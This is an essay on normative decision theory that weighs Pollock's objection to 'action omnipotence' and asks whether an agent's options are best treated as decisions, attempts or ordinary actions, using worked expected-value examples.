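# Restricting Decision Theory to Well-Behaved Actions or Revising It to Evaluate Every Action

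## How decision theory values an action, and where the method breaks down

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Its normative form offers a rule for choosing well, given the agent's own beliefs and wants. Whether people follow the rule is a question for psychology and economics. The standard rule is to choose the available action with the highest expected value, or any of the highest if several tie. Philosophers dispute many parts of this picture, including the assumption examined here, that an agent can do whatever it chooses to do. John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, named this assumption "action omnipotence" and argued against it in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002). Much of what follows draws on that paper.

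An option is one of the things the agent is choosing between, as the theory represents it. Outcomes are the ways things may turn out, divided so that exactly one occurs and described fully enough to include everything the agent cares about. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Utilities must represent the relative sizes of the gaps in value between outcomes as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains how to derive such numbers from preferences between gambles. If someone likes Cardiff best of three holidays and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's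 to Cardiff's. The scale's zero point and unit are set by convention.

The expected value of an action A is then the average utility of the outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given that the agent performs A:

EV(A) = Σ U(O) · P(O given A)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes O. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* applies the formula to a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She puts the utility of studying and passing at 1, of studying and failing at −8, of having fun and passing at 5, and of having fun and failing at −2. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. So

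EV(study) = 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1

EV(don't study) = 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6

and she should study. The words "given A" carry the whole result. Had she used a single probability of passing for both options, not studying would have won whatever that probability was, because 5 beats 1 and −2 beats −8.

### What "given A" means

Probability theory has a ready account of "the probability of O given A", the ratio formula:

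P(O given A) = P(O and A) / P(A), provided that P(A) is greater than 0.

Suppose the student has credence 0.5 that she will study and credence 0.45 that she will both study and pass. Dividing 0.45 by 0.5 gives the 0.9 used above. This calculation sets aside every possibility in which she does not study and finds the share of the remaining probability in which she passes.

The proviso matters because if P(A) is 0, the formula comes to 0 divided by 0. P(O and A) is also 0 in that case, since a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, explains the difficulty using multiplication. Everyone agrees that P(O and A) should equal P(O given A) times P(A). When P(A) is 0, both sides of that equation are 0 whatever number stands for P(O given A), so 0.9 and 0.2 both satisfy it. The standard treatment therefore leaves the conditional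 probability undefined.

This is awkward for decision theory because a student who is certain that she will not study has no expected value for studying. She has no number to compare with the −0.6, so she cannot follow the instruction to take the option with the highest number. Yet it seems as sensible as before to ask how she would fare if she studied. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, concludes from cases of this general sort that the ratio is an inadequate analysis of an idea people already had, and proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion instead. Myrvold is wary because anyone who wants probabilities conditional on something of probability zero has to say which ones exist and what values they take, and the unconditional probabilities will not settle the matter.

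According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that an agent who is still deliberating should assign no probability at all to the actions under consideration. If they are right, the denominator is missing for every option, not just for those the agent has ruled out. James Joyce disagrees, according to the encyclopedia's *Causal Decision Theory*. He thinks a deliberating agent may sensibly have credences about its own future acts, as it may about any other event.

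The ratio formula belongs to only one of two readings of "given A". Evidential decision theory, classically stated by Richard Jeffrey, uses the ratio, which gives the probability of O once the agent adds A to its beliefs. Causal decision theory uses the probability that O would occur if the agent performed A, holding fixed whatever the action could not influence. The readings can disagree when an action is a sign of something it does not cause. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a smoker who is convinced that smoking is harmless but that one gene produces both the desire to smoke and cancer. Smoking is worth 1 to this person and cancer is worth −10; the credence in cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. On the evidential reading, smoking has an expected value of −7 and abstaining −2, so the smoker should stop. On the causal reading, the smoker should continue,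 because smoking cannot change whether the gene is present and adds 1 either way. Defenders of the evidential reading reply that the smoker can already feel the desire, which is all the evidence there is, so acting on it makes cancer no more probable. Causal theories can work without a probability for A, so the division by zero is primarily a problem for evidential theories. Pollock means his objection to apply to both. He leaves open which kind of probability goes into the formula and says that his problem does not depend on the choice.

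### The bus strike

Pollock's opening example is a choice between two ordinary actions, going to a film and staying at home with a book. The person choosing would enjoy the film more. But the only way to get there is by bus, there is talk of a strike, and the person thinks it 50% likely that no bus is running. That should surely affect the choice, but it doesn't affect the expected value of going to the film, which averages only over possibilities in which the person does go, and therefore in which the bus came.

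Pollock gives no figures, but some invented ones make the failure easy to see. Let an evening at the film be worth 10, an evening with the book 7, and an evening at a bus stop 2. Given that the person goes to the film, the probability of spending the evening at the bus stop is 0, and so

EV(go to the film) = 10 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 10

which beats the book. Yet someone who settles on the film and sets out can expect only 10 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6, which does not. Now raise the chance of a strike to 99%. What the person can expect from setting out drops to 2.08, while the expected value of going remains 10. At 100% the probability of going is 0 and, by the ratio formula, the expected value disappears altogether. A measure that holds steady at 10 as the film slips out of reach, and then has no value at all, is not tracking what the person needs to know.

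The encyclopedia's article on causal decision theory describes a driver who comes to a flooded stretch of road. Driving through it may have a high expected value because it is the quickest way to the destination, but deciding to drive through it may have a low expected value because the water might be deep enough to swamp the car.

Besides failing to count the risk, the method can give an action a bonus it doesn't deserve. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, considers someone who is almost sure they can raise their arms but gives a little credence to the possibility that their muscles have stopped working, or that they are a brain in a vat with no arms. They would hate either to be true. Given that they raise their arms, neither is true. Raising them therefore gets a higher expected value than not raising them, only because it rules out these unwelcome possibilities, although nobody has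 a reason to raise their arms in order to avoid being paralysed. Schwarz points out that the bonus appears on both the evidential and the causal reading.

One objection is that the film example is badly set up, and that the choice is really between *trying* to go to the film and staying in. Pollock agrees that working decision analysts frame choices this way. They move the uncertainty out of the action and into its consequences, so that the evening at the bus stop becomes one of the outcomes and gets its proper weight. He also reports that some decision theorists regard their subject as abstract mathematics that does not specify what counts as an action, so no example about buses could refute it. He accepts either move as a stipulation, but the classic texts apply the theory to ordinary actions that people deliberate about. Jeffrey's examples include taking a bottle of red wine to a dinner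 party, though the bottle can break on the way, and Leonard Savage's include breaking a sixth egg into a bowl that already holds five good ones. If the formula is to apply only to something else, then in Pollock's view it needs a second theory to specify what that is before anyone can use it to decide what to do. That seems fair, and even if the reformulation may well be the right repair, it has to be defended.

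### Three troubles and two responses

The strike example is a little underdescribed, because the person's choice to go to the film could fail in different ways. If they walk to the stop and wait an hour for nothing, they tried to go and failed. If they hear on the radio that the buses are off, and have no other plan for getting there, probably nothing they could still do would count as trying.

In the more familiar kind of failure, the agent tries to perform an action, something prevents it, and the agent bears any losses from the attempt. A stranger case is being unable even to try, which Pollock illustrates with a wooden block. Someone shows you the block, burns it up in an incinerator, and then asks you to paint it red. You can't paint it, and nothing you could do would count as trying. If you are unsure before the block is burned whether you will get the chance to paint it, that doubt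 should count against a plan to do so, and the greater the doubt, the more it should count.

The remaining problem arises even when nothing prevents the agent from acting. The student who is certain that she will not study may have her books on the desk and the evening free. She could try, and she would succeed if she did. But because she gives studying a probability of 0, the ratio formula gives it no expected value. When an agent only doubts that it would succeed or get the chance to try, the formula still gives the action an expected value, but a misleading one. The two problems overlap in one case. If performing an action requires having been able to try it, as Pollock assumes, then an agent who is certain that it cannot try must also give the action probability 0.

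Pollock uses the first two troubles to say which actions would be free of them. An action A is infallibly performable if and only if

P(A given try-A) = 1 and P(can-try-A) = 1

where try-A is the proposition that the agent tries to do A, and can-try-A the proposition that it is able to try when the time comes. The first condition excludes doubt about success and the second excludes doubt about getting as far as an attempt. An action can meet either without the other. Someone may be sure of hitting a nail if handed a hammer and unsure whether there is a hammer in the house. The two doubts also compound. An agent that is 90% sure of being able to try, 80% sure of succeeding if it tries, and sure to try if it can, should be only 72% confident that a resolution to do A will end in A. The expected-value formula proceeds as though the figure were 100%. When both conditions hold, the figure is 100%,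 and the bus-strike objection has nothing to work on.

The definition does not resolve the student's case. Nothing prevents her from studying, but she is certain not to try, so the ratio formula gives no value for P(study given try-to-study) either and cannot be used to check the first condition. An action can therefore be wholly within an agent's power and still have no expected value.

One of two broad responses is to keep the formula but restrict what it applies to. On this approach, an agent's options are things it can be sure of carrying out, usually taken to be decisions, intentions or attempts. Judgements about films and dinner parties are then derived from judgements about these options. Schwarz lists Jordan Howard Sobel, Paul Weirich, James Joyce and Brian Hedden among those who have proposed theories of this type, and Mullen (2018) argues in a doctoral thesis that an agent's options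 are typically the decisions it is certain it can make. Defenders of this approach have to show that agents have such options and that ranking them gives sensible advice about ordinary actions.

Redefinition keeps the ordinary actions and changes the measure, or what is measured, so that each action receives a value. Pollock, for example, revises the measure of an action's worth to account for agents that may fail or may be unable to try. Hájek's idea of taking conditional probability as basic bears on actions of probability zero, which would otherwise lack a value. A defender of redefinition must explain why a rational agent should maximise the new quantity rather than another that gives the same answers in familiar cases.

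## The case for choosing only among decisions or attempts

Working decision analysts would treat the bus-strike choice as one between trying to go to the film, worth 6 on the earlier figures, and staying in with the book, worth 7. The person should therefore stay in.

Pollock gives another case in which this repair works neatly. Someone offers you $10 to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes' time or $100 to wiggle your right one, and you have to choose now. Your right finger is paralysed at the moment, and you don't know whether the paralysis will have worn off by then. Given that you wiggle the right finger you get $100, so wiggling it has the higher expected value however slim the chance of recovery. Now let the options be attempts, and let p be the probability that the right finger will move if you try to move it. Then

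EV(try left) = $10 × 1 = $10

EV(try right) = $100 × p

and the right finger is the better choice only if p is above 0.1, which is surely correct. Pollock once believed that it would work everywhere, on the grounds that people who cannot do a thing can at least try. He has since given that up. Henry Kyburg, a philosopher of probability, suggested to him in conversation that decisions might serve instead. Deciding is not the same as trying, since people often decide to do things and never get round to them, but the strategy is the same: find something the agent can be sure of doing, and treat every remaining doubt as a doubt about its consequences.

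### Jane at the creek

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, offers a more systematic argument. He starts from a sense of "ought" that depends on what the agent believes. Suppose your friend has a headache, and you have some pills that you reasonably believe are painkillers but are really rat poison. In this sense, you ought to give your friend the pills. Hedden thinks this "ought" has to guide the agent, give others a basis for praising or criticising the agent, and help them predict what a rational agent will do. He then asks what options must be like for "ought" to serve these three purposes.

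Decision theory needs an account of what counts as an option because the expected-value formula applies to far more than actions. The proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has a very high expected value, but it isn't true that anyone ought to bring it about now, because nobody can. Hedden therefore requires that agents be able to carry out their options. Advice to do the impossible is poor guidance, nobody deserves criticism for ignoring it, and nobody would predict that a rational agent will follow it.

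Hedden argues that the agent must also *believe* she is able to do whatever counts as her option. Suppose Jane is out hiking and comes to a raging creek. She can in fact ford it (where fording it includes getting across), look for an easier crossing upstream, or turn back. Fording has the highest expected value, since she could then carry on without a detour. But the water is fast and mid-thigh deep, and she seriously doubts that she would make it. Hedden denies that she ought to ford the creek. She is in no position to know that she can, it would be bizarre to call her irrational for holding back, and nobody who knew her state of mind would expect her to wade in.

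The trouble is the same as with the bus, as some invented figures show. Let crossing and walking on be worth 10 to Jane, the detour 6, and being swept downstream −40, and suppose she gives herself a 70% chance of getting across if she decides to ford. Then

EV(ford) = 10

EV(decide to ford) = 10 × 0.7 + (−40) × 0.3 = −5

She would have to be more than 92% confident of crossing before deciding to ford beat the detour.

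Hedden's remaining requirement is that agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. Suppose Twin Jane has the same beliefs and desires as Jane and also faces a creek, but is unable to ford it. If an agent's options are whatever she is able to do, Jane ought to ford her creek and Twin Jane ought to go home, although neither woman could tell by introspection which of the two she is. If both go home, only Jane has failed to do what she ought, which Hedden finds intolerable.

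An obvious repair is to let the agent's beliefs about her abilities determine her options. This gives Jane and Twin Jane the same options, and excludes fording for anyone who doubts she can do it. But an overconfident hiker would then have an option she cannot carry out, and the theory might imply that she ought to take it. Counting only the abilities an agent knows she has avoids this problem, but Jane and Twin Jane can then differ in their options again. If both are confident that they can ford the creek and only Jane is right, then only Jane knows that she can, so only she has the option, and Twin Jane has no way of discovering that she lacks it.

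Hedden attributes the view that options are abilities to Jeffrey and to the philosopher David Lewis. The blog post *What are our options? (again)* objects that Lewis also required an agent's options to be the most detailed things it can make true at will, and to cover every possibility between them. Jane's fording the creek entails that she is strong enough to ford it. If options can be that detailed, each of her other options should also include the fact that she is strong enough. But then no option covers the possibility that she is too weak, because she cannot make herself too weak. So fording is not an option on Lewis's definition, but by the same reasoning, neither is anything else. The correction seems fair as a reading of Lewis, but it does not answer Hedden's objection to the view that options are simply abilities.

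Hedden proposes that an agent's options at a time are all and only the decisions it can make at that time. He means complete decisions, so deciding to accept an invitation is a different option from deciding to accept it and write the article. The proposal meets his requirements only if the agent's own mind determines which decisions it can make. This holds, for example, on the view of Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, that you can decide to do anything except what you believe you would fail to do even if you decided to do it. Hedden supports this view with a puzzle due to Gregory Kavka. In an hour you will be offered a drink that would make you ill for a while, and you will receive a large sum if you decide *now* to drink it, whether or not you go through with it. It seems that you cannot win the money, because you know you would change your mind when the hour was up and so you cannot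 decide to drink.

If Bratman is right, an agent that knows its own beliefs knows which decisions are open to it, and its double has the same options. Hedden adds that this still holds if strong aversions can also make a decision unavailable, since aversions are states of mind too. Koon (2020) objects in *Options Must Be External* that even the ability to decide depends on the world outside the agent's head, and that no account of options could meet all of Hedden's requirements.

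### What decisions get right

Two of Hedden's cases support his proposal independently of those requirements. In one, you would like to skip church tomorrow, but you believe that God punishes people who decide to stay away and spares those who forget or sleep through the alarm. Suppose that staying at home is worth 5, church is worth 0 and God's wrath costs 20, and that you think it only 10% likely that, if you stay at home, you will have decided to. Then

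EV(stay at home) = 5 − 20 × 0.1 = 3

EV(decide to stay at home) = 5 − 20 = −15

The figures are invented, but the structure is Hedden's. Staying at home beats church only because you would probably do it by accident, which doesn't help someone deliberating about whether to do it. Evaluating the decision counts the punishment against deciding to stay at home. Pollock draws the opposite conclusion from effects of this kind. He thinks they can make a decision a poor guide to whether the action itself is worth choosing.

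The other case is Professor Procrastinate, which Hedden adapts from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The editors of a prestigious volume invite you to contribute. The best outcome is that you accept and write the article, and the worst is that you accept and don't write it. You are able to accept and write, and you believe you are, but you also believe that if you accept, you will put off the writing forever. If your options are to accept or to decline, declining has the higher expected value. If your options are to accept and write, to accept and not write, or to decline, accepting and writing has the highest expected value. It seems that you ought to decline and also that you ought to accept and write, but you cannot do both.

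Hedden attributes the problem to the freedom to divide up the options in different ways. An agent has only one set of available decisions, and your best one is to decline, because you expect any decision that involves accepting to end with angry editors. On Bratman's view, you cannot decide to accept and write. Even if you could, the decision would have a low expected value, because you would not expect to carry it out.

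This may seem to excuse laziness. Hedden replies that you can still be criticized, but not for the decision to decline. You may be at fault for being unable to control what you do later, for past lapses that gave you good reason to distrust yourself, or for believing without good evidence that you would procrastinate. The reply is coherent, but it commits Hedden to treating your own future conduct as a circumstance to plan around, like the depth of the creek.

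### How sure the agent must be

Hedden's requirement is stated in terms of belief, which is compatible with some doubt. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, gives a case that shows why any doubt causes trouble. Two levers each deliver $100 when pulled. Lever *a* works, but lever *b* sometimes jams, and you have credence 0.5 that it would jam now. Pulling *a* and pulling *b* have the same expected value, $100, because you can't pull *b* if it jams. If those were your options, either would be permissible, but you should plainly choose *a*. Trying to pull *b* is worth only $50. If the chance of a jam is reduced to 1%, trying to pull *b* is worth $99. You would now naturally say that you believe you can pull *b*, but *a* is still the better choice, even though pulling *a* and pulling *b* still have the same expected value.

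The case requires that something be an option for an agent only if the agent has credence 1 that it can do it, a condition Schwarz associates above all with Jordan Howard Sobel. Sobel also stipulated that a rational agent is certain it can do something only when it really can. The agent's options are then within its power, and the conflict between what it can do and what it thinks it can do never arises. Schwarz reasonably asks why anyone should accept this stipulation.

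Sobel's condition has two possible motives. In the blog post *What are our options?*, Schwarz supposes that its defenders want decision theory to guide action, and therefore want the agent to have access to its own options. This motive is not very persuasive on its own. As Schwarz points out in *Objects of Choice*, a rational agent need not be certain of its own beliefs and desires, so it is unclear why it should have to be certain of its options. The lever case provides a better motive, because even a 1% doubt about being able to pull the lever spoiled the comparison.

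Being certain that you can do something is still not enough to make it an option. Schwarz imagines a choice between two berries, one a blueberry and the other a poisonous tutsan berry, when you don't know which is which. You may be certain that you can eat the blueberry, in the sense that one of the decisions open to you would lead to your eating it. If "eat the blueberry" were an option, it would have an excellent expected value, but you would have no idea how to take it. Schwarz therefore considers requiring instead that the agent could become certain of doing the thing simply by deciding to do it. "Eat the blueberry" fails this condition because no decision about the berries could make you certain that you were eating the blueberry. Picking the berry on the left meets it, provided you are certain that your hand will do what you decide.

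Paul Weirich also treats decisions as the things people choose, partly for different reasons. According to Schwarz, one reason is that people often decide now what they will do later, such as what to cook this evening or where to spend a holiday. The immediate result is an intention rather than a meal or a journey, so it is natural to say that they are choosing an intention. Another reason is that a decision can be worth making for its own sake, as when someone settles a choice to stop worrying about it. Mullen attributes to Weirich the same worry about actions that may fail, and also a more modest defence than Hedden's. This defence is that agents are certain and correct about which decisions they can make in a wide range of cases, which supports the view even if they are not in every case.

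### Why "raise my arms" is a bad option

Schwarz argues that choosing only among simple bodily movements doesn't avoid the doubts raised by the examples of creeks and faulty levers. In Schwarz's example, a person raises their arms and gets a bonus for not being a brain in a vat.

Suppose that you have credence 0.001 that you are paralysed or a brain in a vat, and that either would be worth −1000 to you. Having working arms is worth 0, and trying to raise them costs 0.5 in effort. You are as likely to try as not, whether or not your arms work, and if they work you will succeed. Raising your arms entails that you have arms and that they work, so

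EV(raise) = −0.5

Not raising them is compatible with the horrible possibilities. On the evidential reading you set aside every case in which your arms go up, which removes about half of the total probability and none of the part in which you are paralysed or envatted. The share of that part therefore doubles to about 0.002, and

EV(don't raise) ≈ −1000 × 0.002 = −2

On the causal reading, the probability stays at 0.001 and the value is about −1. Either way, you should raise your arms whenever you face the choice, although doing so takes effort and achieves nothing. The problem is that one of the options entails something the agent cannot bring about.

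Now put attempts in place of movements. A brain in a vat can presumably try to raise its arms, so trying leaves the probability of the bad cases at 0.001, and so does not trying:

EV(try) = −1000 × 0.001 − 0.5 = −1.5

EV(don't try) = −1000 × 0.001 = −1

The bonus is gone, and the difference of 0.5 is exactly the wasted effort. The original mistake can matter even if the chance of paralysis is small. If nothing else is at stake, any positive credence in a state the agent dislikes gives the agent a spurious reason to do whatever it could not do in that state.

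### From "ought" and "can" to acts of will

Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, bases the case for restriction on how people ordinarily judge one another's choices. We think doctors should examine their patients, even though, given all the facts, it would be better to skip the examination and start the best treatment at once. We consider only the agent's perspective, so two agents with the same perspective should get the same verdict. We also assume that agents *can* do what we say they ought to do. If Jones is lost in the woods and his phone's battery is dead, it would be absurd to say he ought to consult the map on it. "Can" here means that everything needed for the act is in place, so that whether it happens is entirely up to the agent. Someone who knows how to play the piano but has no piano available cannot play in this sense.

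Together these assumptions have a surprising consequence. Suppose that someone ought to do A:

1. Her perspective settles that she ought to do A.
2. "Ought" implies "can", so her perspective also settles that she can do A.
3. Her perspective settles that she has an ability only if her evidence entails that she has it.
4. So her evidence entails that she can do A.

By the same reasoning, a chess player's evidence must also rule out any better move, since it can hardly be true that she ought to move the bishop if moving the rook would be better. And what someone ought to do by utilitarian standards may differ from what she ought to do by Kantian ones, or in order to get rich, so she must have conclusive evidence that each of these acts is available. Hardly anyone has evidence like that about ordinary actions.

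Schwarz finds it unattractive to give up either the idea that verdicts depend only on perspective or the link between "ought" and "can". He looks instead at what we say when an agent is mistaken about its abilities. He adapts Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it and the other would kill the patient, and Jill cannot find out which. She ought to give drug A. Now suppose that, without her knowledge, someone has replaced the contents of the drug A packet with drug C. Jill cannot give drug A, so it seems wrong to say that she ought to. She ought instead to give the drug *in the packet marked A*, which she can do.

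The new description faces the same problem. The packet might be empty, or Jill might be about to have her first epileptic seizure and be unable to open it, and her evidence does not quite rule out either. When we consider the possible seizure, we are inclined to say only that she ought to *try* to open the packet. Each time her evidence leaves it open whether she can do something, we fall back on an act that depends less on circumstances she is unsure of. Schwarz concludes that the judgements ultimately concern special acts of trying, deciding or willing, which he calls "willings", whose availability is not in doubt. W. D. Ross and H. A. Prichard, two British moral philosophers, had defended the same idea on similar grounds in works published in 1939 and 1949.

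An easy objection is that we ordinarily say that the doctor should give the drug or that the player should move the rook, not that they should decide or try to. Schwarz replies that in ordinary conversation we ignore remote possibilities such as seizures, and that in the possibilities that remain, a person does something exactly when they will it. "Jill ought to give drug A" can therefore be true in one conversation and false in another where somebody has raised the possibility of tampering. Lewis had proposed a similar account of the word "know".

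Schwarz has a separate argument that does not use the link between "ought" and "can". If the drugs have not been tampered with and we ignore remote possibilities, Jill knows that she can cure her patient, because either B or C would do it, though she doesn't know which. If curing him were one of her options, it would be certain to have the best outcome and would wrongly rank above drug A. The problem is the same as with the berries. An option's description has to leave the agent in no doubt about which choice would amount to it, and for any outward act there is a gap between the decision and the deed where such doubt can arise. Schwarz thinks this is essentially why Sobel, Weirich and James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, all take options to be acts of the will.

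This argument concerns what our judgements presuppose, and those presuppositions could be false. Schwarz himself ends by treating willings as a useful fiction, which leads him to a different model of options. A defender of restriction needs the stronger conclusion that agents really have options of this kind.

### What restriction preserves

If decisions and attempts are well-behaved, choosing only among them has considerable advantages. The expected-value formula stays the same on either reading of "given A", and existing results about it still hold. The agent ought only ever to make a decision or an attempt, which is always something it can do. It can also, in principle, work out which one to make from the information it has. Jane, for example, can know what to decide without first discovering whether she is the twin who can cross the creek.

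The restricted theory also explains why ranking ordinary actions directly so often gives good results. Schwarz describes someone choosing between pizza and pasta in a restaurant. Either order might fail, because the kitchen has run out or the waiter refuses to serve, but the chance of failure and its cost are much the same for both. Let s be the chance that an order succeeds, and let F be the value of the evening if it fails. Then

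EV(try for pasta) = s · EV(pasta) + (1 − s) · F

EV(try for pizza) = s · EV(pizza) + (1 − s) · F

EV(try for pasta) − EV(try for pizza) = s · [EV(pasta) − EV(pizza)]

As long as s is greater than 0, the better dish is also the better thing to try for, so the diner can ignore attempts. This shortcut fails when the risks differ, as with the film that depended on a bus and the book already in the house. Schwarz notes that it can also fail in the restaurant if the pasta has a long, difficult name and the diner minds being embarrassed.

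## Whether any action is certain to be available

The restricted theory requires options that are infallibly performable, meaning that the agent is certain it will be able to try them when the time comes and certain it will succeed if it tries. Pollock doubts that any such options exist. He considers the most likely candidates, the simplest of which are bodily movements.

### Bodily movements

Philosophers of action call an act basic if the agent does not do it *by* doing something else. You turn on a light by flicking a switch, and you flick the switch by moving a finger, but normally you just move the finger. Most of what can go wrong with an action goes wrong at some step in a sequence like this, so it seems safe to apply the expected-value formula to the basic act that starts it. Pollock had heard this suggestion but had never seen it in print.

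The bet on the paralysed finger shows why it fails. Wiggling a finger is about as simple as physical actions get, but when the options were the movements themselves, the formula ranked moving the $100 finger highest, however unlikely that finger was to move.

It is also hard to say which actions the restriction would cover. Pollock observes that no type of physical action is basic every time someone performs it. A person with a paralysed finger can wiggle it with the other hand, and an undersea robot with a faulty arm can move that arm with its good one. Someone choosing now what to do in ten minutes may not know whether the movement will be basic then. A few mental actions, such as recalling your mother's maiden name, may be basic whenever they happen, but people sometimes try to remember and fail.

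### Decisions

Pollock's main objections to evaluating decisions are not about whether people can make them. Suppose that deciding to run for Congress would make your wife angry and leave you feeling guilty, but actually running would do neither, because she would get excited and you would see that it was the right thing to do. Pollock thinks it is a mistake to judge running by the anger and guilt that deciding to run would cause.

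A defender of decisions can fairly reply that you will not run without having decided to, so the anger is one of the campaign's drawbacks even if running doesn't cause it. And if the decision is sure to lead to the campaign, your wife's later excitement is also a consequence of the decision, so the formula includes it.

His other objection concerns the gap between deciding and doing. You decide to go to the grocery store this afternoon, one task after another distracts you, and the afternoon passes without your ever having changed your mind. Let a trip to the store be worth 10, an afternoon in the garden 6 and a frittered afternoon 0. If you are sure to garden if you decide to, but only 50% likely to make it to the store, then

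EV(decide to go to the store) = 10 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 5

EV(decide to garden) = 6

The figures are invented. Pollock holds that your distractibility lowers the value of *deciding* to go but does not affect whether you should go.

Pollock counts the 50% chance that a bus strike will keep you from getting there, but not the same chance that distractions will. The difference is that a strike would make you unable to go, while distractions would not. He counts inability against an action, but not the agent's own failure to carry it out. Hedden counts both, so on his view Professor Procrastinate ought to turn down the invitation. The grocery case therefore reveals a disagreement about whether to treat your own future lapses as facts to plan around, more than it refutes the proposal that options are decisions.

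Terry Connolly asked Pollock whether an addicted smoker can really decide to stop smoking or can only pay lip service to the idea, and Pollock left the question open. Mullen answers that some smokers cannot decide to stop, and lists four kinds of obstacle to making a decision: an outside force, an addiction or phobia, finding the act too repugnant (as most people would find torturing kittens), and believing that the decision would have no effect. Mullen points out that people can be wrong about any of these, so a smoker may be wrongly certain that she can decide to quit.

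### Attempts and the burnt block

Even if decisions are not certain to be available, attempts might be. Pollock's main counterexample is a block of wood that someone burns in front of you before asking you to paint it red. He argues that you cannot try to paint it because you believe it is gone. If the burning was a trick and the block is intact, somebody else could paint it, but you cannot even try as long as you are fooled. If the block really has burned and you don't know, you cannot paint it, but you may be able to try, for example by throwing a switch that you think will turn on a ring of paint sprayers around it.

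These verdicts rest on Pollock's account of trying, in which trying to do anything more complicated than a basic movement means trying to carry out a plan for doing it. The plan may be one you have worked out, or a stored routine such as the way home from the office. You can decide to do something before you have a plan, as people do when they decide to fly to Los Angeles before choosing a flight, but you cannot try to do it if you still have no plan when the time comes to act. You also cannot try if the plan requires paint and you have none, or if it requires you to know which block in a pile is the right one and you don't. For simple movements, Pollock is unsure whether someone who knows that a finger has been amputated can still try to wiggle it.

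He also argues that a choice always comes before the action it concerns. If "now" means this very instant, you are either already doing the thing or not doing it, and it is too late to decide. Something can go wrong between the choice and the attempt, whether the gap is years or a fraction of a second. The paint may run out, or you may learn that the block has burned. Perfect knowledge of your present state of mind would not help, because whether you can try depends on your state of mind later.

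The timing argument seems to me the stronger of the two, since it would survive even if Pollock were wrong about the burnt block.

### Trying to try

He may well be wrong that nobody can try to do what they believe to be impossible. McGinn agrees with him in *Trying*, but Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, argue that people do this quite often. You may be certain that a brick wall will not fall over however hard you push, and still try to push it over for exercise, or to show the shareholders of a wall-building company how strong it is. The demonstration would be a fraud if you only pretended to try.

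Holguín and Lederman also explain why we often seem unable to try. People asked to lift a rock while staying still tend to reply that they wouldn't know how to begin, but when asked to lift it using only their minds, they stare at it and scrunch up their faces. Holguín and Lederman infer that in the first case people merely hadn't thought of a way to try. They name Pollock as someone who relies on the belief constraint they reject. By their reasoning, a person who has watched the block burn could presumably try to paint it by force of will.

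There is a serious objection to this. Ludwig's *Trying the Impossible* (1995) defends the related view that people can *intend* what they believe to be impossible, and replies to Fred Adams, who asks what would then make an attempt an attempt at one thing rather than another. If belief set no limit, it seems that someone could try to fly across the Atlantic by typing out the abstract of a paper. Anyone who says that you can will paint onto a pile of ash must answer the same question. But the wall example avoids this problem, because pushing is obviously the right sort of thing to do to a wall you are trying to push over. That example is enough to show that certainty of failure does not always rule out trying.

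Holguín and Lederman use this result to defend a claim about trying itself. They define three properties:

- Doing something is *essentially successful* if and only if, necessarily, anyone who tries to do it does it.
- Doing something is *essentially attempted* if and only if, necessarily, anyone who does it tries to do it.
- Doing something is *agentially perfect* if and only if it is both.

Staying calm is not essentially successful, because people can try to stay calm and fail. Thinking about Confucius might be essentially successful, because perhaps you cannot try to think about him without already having him in mind. But it is not essentially attempted, since he can come to mind without your trying. Holguín and Lederman argue that trying is agentially perfect, because trying to do something and trying to *try* to do it are the same thing.

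"Try" here has a very permissive sense, in which someone who bought plane tickets to Nepal and then had to cancel the trip has tried to climb Everest. In this sense, it is hard to describe a person who tried to try to lift a rock with their mind but failed to try. Perhaps they scrunched up their face in the wrong way, but that hardly seems to matter. Conversely, a person advised to try to try to move an immovable wall can follow the advice by pushing at it, which suggests that trying already includes trying to try.

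Holguín and Lederman admit that these arguments would not be enough on their own, and rest much of their case on the weakness of the objections. In one objection, a yoga teacher tells a student not to *try* to breathe from the diaphragm but to let it happen naturally. The student tries to obey and ends up breathing from the diaphragm deliberately. He seems to have tried to breathe that way without trying to try. Holguín and Lederman reply that this is plausible only if "try" means "consciously try". The student was trying to follow an instruction to breathe that way automatically, so in the permissive sense he was trying to try.

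The belief constraint would cause them more trouble. Imagine someone who is certain that squaring the circle is impossible but believes, wrongly if the constraint holds, that people can try to do impossible things. He could not try to square the circle, but he could try to try, since he believes that trying is possible. He could therefore try to try without being able to try, which is why the wall and the rock matter so much to their argument.

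To see how far all this answers Pollock, put "try to paint the block" in place of A in his definition of an infallibly performable action. The two conditions become

P(try to paint given try to try to paint) = 1

P(can try to try to paint) = 1

If Holguín and Lederman are right, anyone who is certain of their thesis meets the first condition. But if trying to try is simply trying, the second condition requires you to be certain that you can try to paint the block. Pollock denies that you are certain of this, and the thesis does not establish it, as Holguín and Lederman acknowledge. You might be unable to try because a malevolent neuroscientist has put a chip in your brain that will kill you just before you try. Or the action might be to prove that some number is prime, where the number has more digits than there are atoms in the universe and you have no way even to think about it.

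So they deny a premise that Pollock needs for the burnt block, but their main thesis is that an attempt to try cannot fail. It leaves open whether you will get the chance to make one. They present the result as support for treating attempts as options, on the ground that options should be things you cannot try and fail to do. The result does support this, and it removes one of the two doubts that undermine the expected-value formula.

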